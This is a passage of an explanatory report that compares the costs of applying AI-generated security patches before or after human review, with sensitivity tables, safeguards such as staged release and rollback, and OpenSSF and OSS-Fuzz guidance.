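| Apply at once and close the report; someone notices a remaining flaw after 200 days | $40,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $44,000 |
| Apply at once and review within 20 days | $4,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |

The last two policies apply the same patches, but one costs nearly five times as much because a bad patch stays in place for 200 days instead of 20.

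Several assumptions make the calculation simpler than a real decision:

- Review finds every fault, and the reviewer can correct it immediately.
- An incomplete patch leaves the daily risk unchanged.
- No patch adds a new vulnerability.
- Each successful attack costs the full amount, even if there is more than one.

The first assumption makes both policies that include a review look better than they are. If 7% of reviewed patches still left the flaw for 200 days and 5% still broke something, as in the 2017 study, each of those policies would cost $15,000 more. Waiting for the review would then cost $26,000, and reviewing afterwards would cost $24,000. The policies would still rank in the same order, but most of the cost would come from flaws that the reviewer missed, so it makes sense to keep fuzzing the program after the review.

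The error rates are also debatable. Team Atlanta's figure of one in five covers both kinds of failure together, so using a fifth for each is pessimistic for the best agents. The two rates combined are closer to the error rate of the weakest agent and model pairing in that test, which got about 40% of its plausible patches wrong.

### What would reverse the order

The table changes one part of the example at a time.

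| Change | Wait for review | Apply and close | Apply and review within 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $11,000 | $44,000 | $9,000 |
| Daily risk of 0.01, as in an active attack | $101,000 | $404,000 | $45,000 |
| Daily risk of 0.0001, as for a flaw few people know about | $2,000 | $8,000 | $5,400 |
| A reviewer is available within two days | $3,000 | $44,000 | $5,400, with review after two days |
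| Breakage costs $200,000 | $11,000 | $80,000 | $45,000 |
| Half the patches leave the flaw open | $11,000 | $104,000 | $15,000 |
| A tenth leave it open and a tenth break something | $11,000 | $22,000 | $5,000 |

During an active attack, when each day of waiting costs $10,000, applying the patch before review is much cheaper than waiting. Waiting is cheaper if few people know about the flaw. With the other numbers unchanged, it is also cheaper if a reviewer is free in less than eight days or if a breakage would cost more than $30,000.

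The cost of a review doesn't affect whether to do it before or after applying the patch, because the organisation pays for it either way. A higher cost does strengthen the case for skipping the review, but with these numbers, applying the patch and closing the report without a review is cheaper than reviewing afterwards only if the review costs more than $36,000.

An incomplete patch can lower or raise the risk, contrary to the assumption that it leaves the risk unchanged. If the patch blocks the one exploit that attackers are using, the remaining risk may be much lower, so a temporary guard can be worth applying. If the flaw was secret and the patch is public, the patch can raise the risk. Suppose the daily risk is 0.0001 while the flaw is secret and 0.001 once attackers can read an incomplete patch. Waiting then costs $2,000, while applying the patch at once and reviewing it within 20 days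 costs $9,000.

The operator of a private service has more reason to patch before review than the maintainer of a public library. The operator can change its own servers without showing anyone the code, and can undo the change in minutes. The maintainer publishes the change to everyone, including attackers, and can't make users install a correction.

An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. Most breakages are minor, but in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. An organisation that couldn't survive a failure like that has reason to review patches even when applying them at once would do less harm on average.

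### Safeguards that change the costs

**Staged release** means giving the patch to a small share of machines first. Suppose 5% of machines get it two days before the rest, and breakage costs rise in proportion to the number of machines. If every breakage shows up within those two days, the expected breakage cost falls from $4,000 to $200. The two-day delay for the other machines adds about $1,500 in attack risk, so the total cost of applying the patch and reviewing it afterwards falls from $9,000 to about $6,700.

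Staging costs more than it saves if fewer than about 40% of the breakages appear in those two days. Crashes usually appear in that time, but subtler damage may not. Staging is also a poor choice during an active attack. At a daily risk of 0.01, the two extra days would cost about $15,000, far more than they could save.

Monitoring shortens the time a bad patch stays in place. Crash reports and error rates can reveal a broken feature, but an incomplete fix usually causes no errors until someone attacks it. Finding one takes active testing, such as fuzzing from the original triggering input. Syzbot found an incomplete fix in the kernel without any information about the fix, because it was already fuzzing the same code.

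Quick rollback limits the harm when a patch breaks something, but it also brings back the vulnerability, so someone has to decide in advance whether a broken feature is worse than an open vulnerability. Sometimes rollback can't undo the damage. If a patch makes a messaging program shorten messages before storing them, going back to the old version doesn't restore the missing words.

**Limits on the patch** can keep the riskiest changes from being applied without review. An organisation might allow only patches that change a few lines in one function, and always require review for code that handles logins, encryption or stored data. Such a rule should prevent some breakage but does little to stop incomplete fixes, which are often very small. Both the login-handler check and the limit of 32 in the message program would pass it. A strict size limit could even favour a check at the crash site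 over the larger change that repairs the cause.

The most important safeguard is to keep the report open until someone has reviewed the patch. A plan to review later is easy to abandon once the crash has stopped, especially in a project with hundreds of reports waiting. A patch that is never reviewed has an expected cost of $44,000, the same as under the policy that closes the report without review. If reviewers skip more than about 6% of the patches, applying patches before review costs more than waiting for it.

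A project can make this less likely by giving each unreviewed patch an expiry date. When the date passes, the system could block the next ordinary release until someone reviews the patch, or stop applying new patches automatically until the backlog is gone. It shouldn't just remove the patch, because that would reopen the flaw.

### Availability in the Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's 2016 contest had no human reviewers, so each system had to decide for itself whether to deploy a patch. A patch could lose points if it slowed a program down or stopped it from working, and rivals could analyse it for weaknesses. Each system therefore had to estimate how a patch would affect its score, and could sometimes do better by leaving a flaw unpatched.

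The contest is a useful precedent for counting the damage a patch does as well as the attacks it prevents. But its referees kept testing whether each program still worked, so a system could discover a bad patch within the eleven-hour final. Few organisations have comparable testing. A company may learn that a patch broke its monthly billing only at the end of the month, after it has stopped monitoring the patch and other updates have come to depend on the new version.

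### OpenSSF's guidance

In the OpenSSF guide *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) write that models can find flaws, generate patches and review code faster than any human team, which they call both an opportunity and a growing operational problem.

Wheeler's guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities advises developers not to assume that a model can correctly fix every flaw, and to plan for fixes that cover only a special case, add a new vulnerability or interfere with the program. According to the guide, models do best when the fix is confined to one line or a few adjacent lines and someone has told them what to fix, and worst when the fix depends on knowledge specific to the project or touches several parts of it.

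That advice supports sending simple fixes through a faster route, but it is hard to tell which fixes are simple. The nginx double free looked like a one-line repair, but the line that rejected the request was missing. A short patch suggests a simple flaw only if the diagnosis is right.

Wheeler also points out that no agent could solve 67 of the 213 PatchBench tasks (31%). A person has to write the fix for flaws like these.

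In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in July that OSS-Fuzz would start offering patches for the bugs it finds. During the beta, Google tests each patch and then has an engineer review it. This caution doesn't prove that review is always worth the wait, but Google could supply the missing numbers by publishing how many tested patches its engineers rejected, and why.
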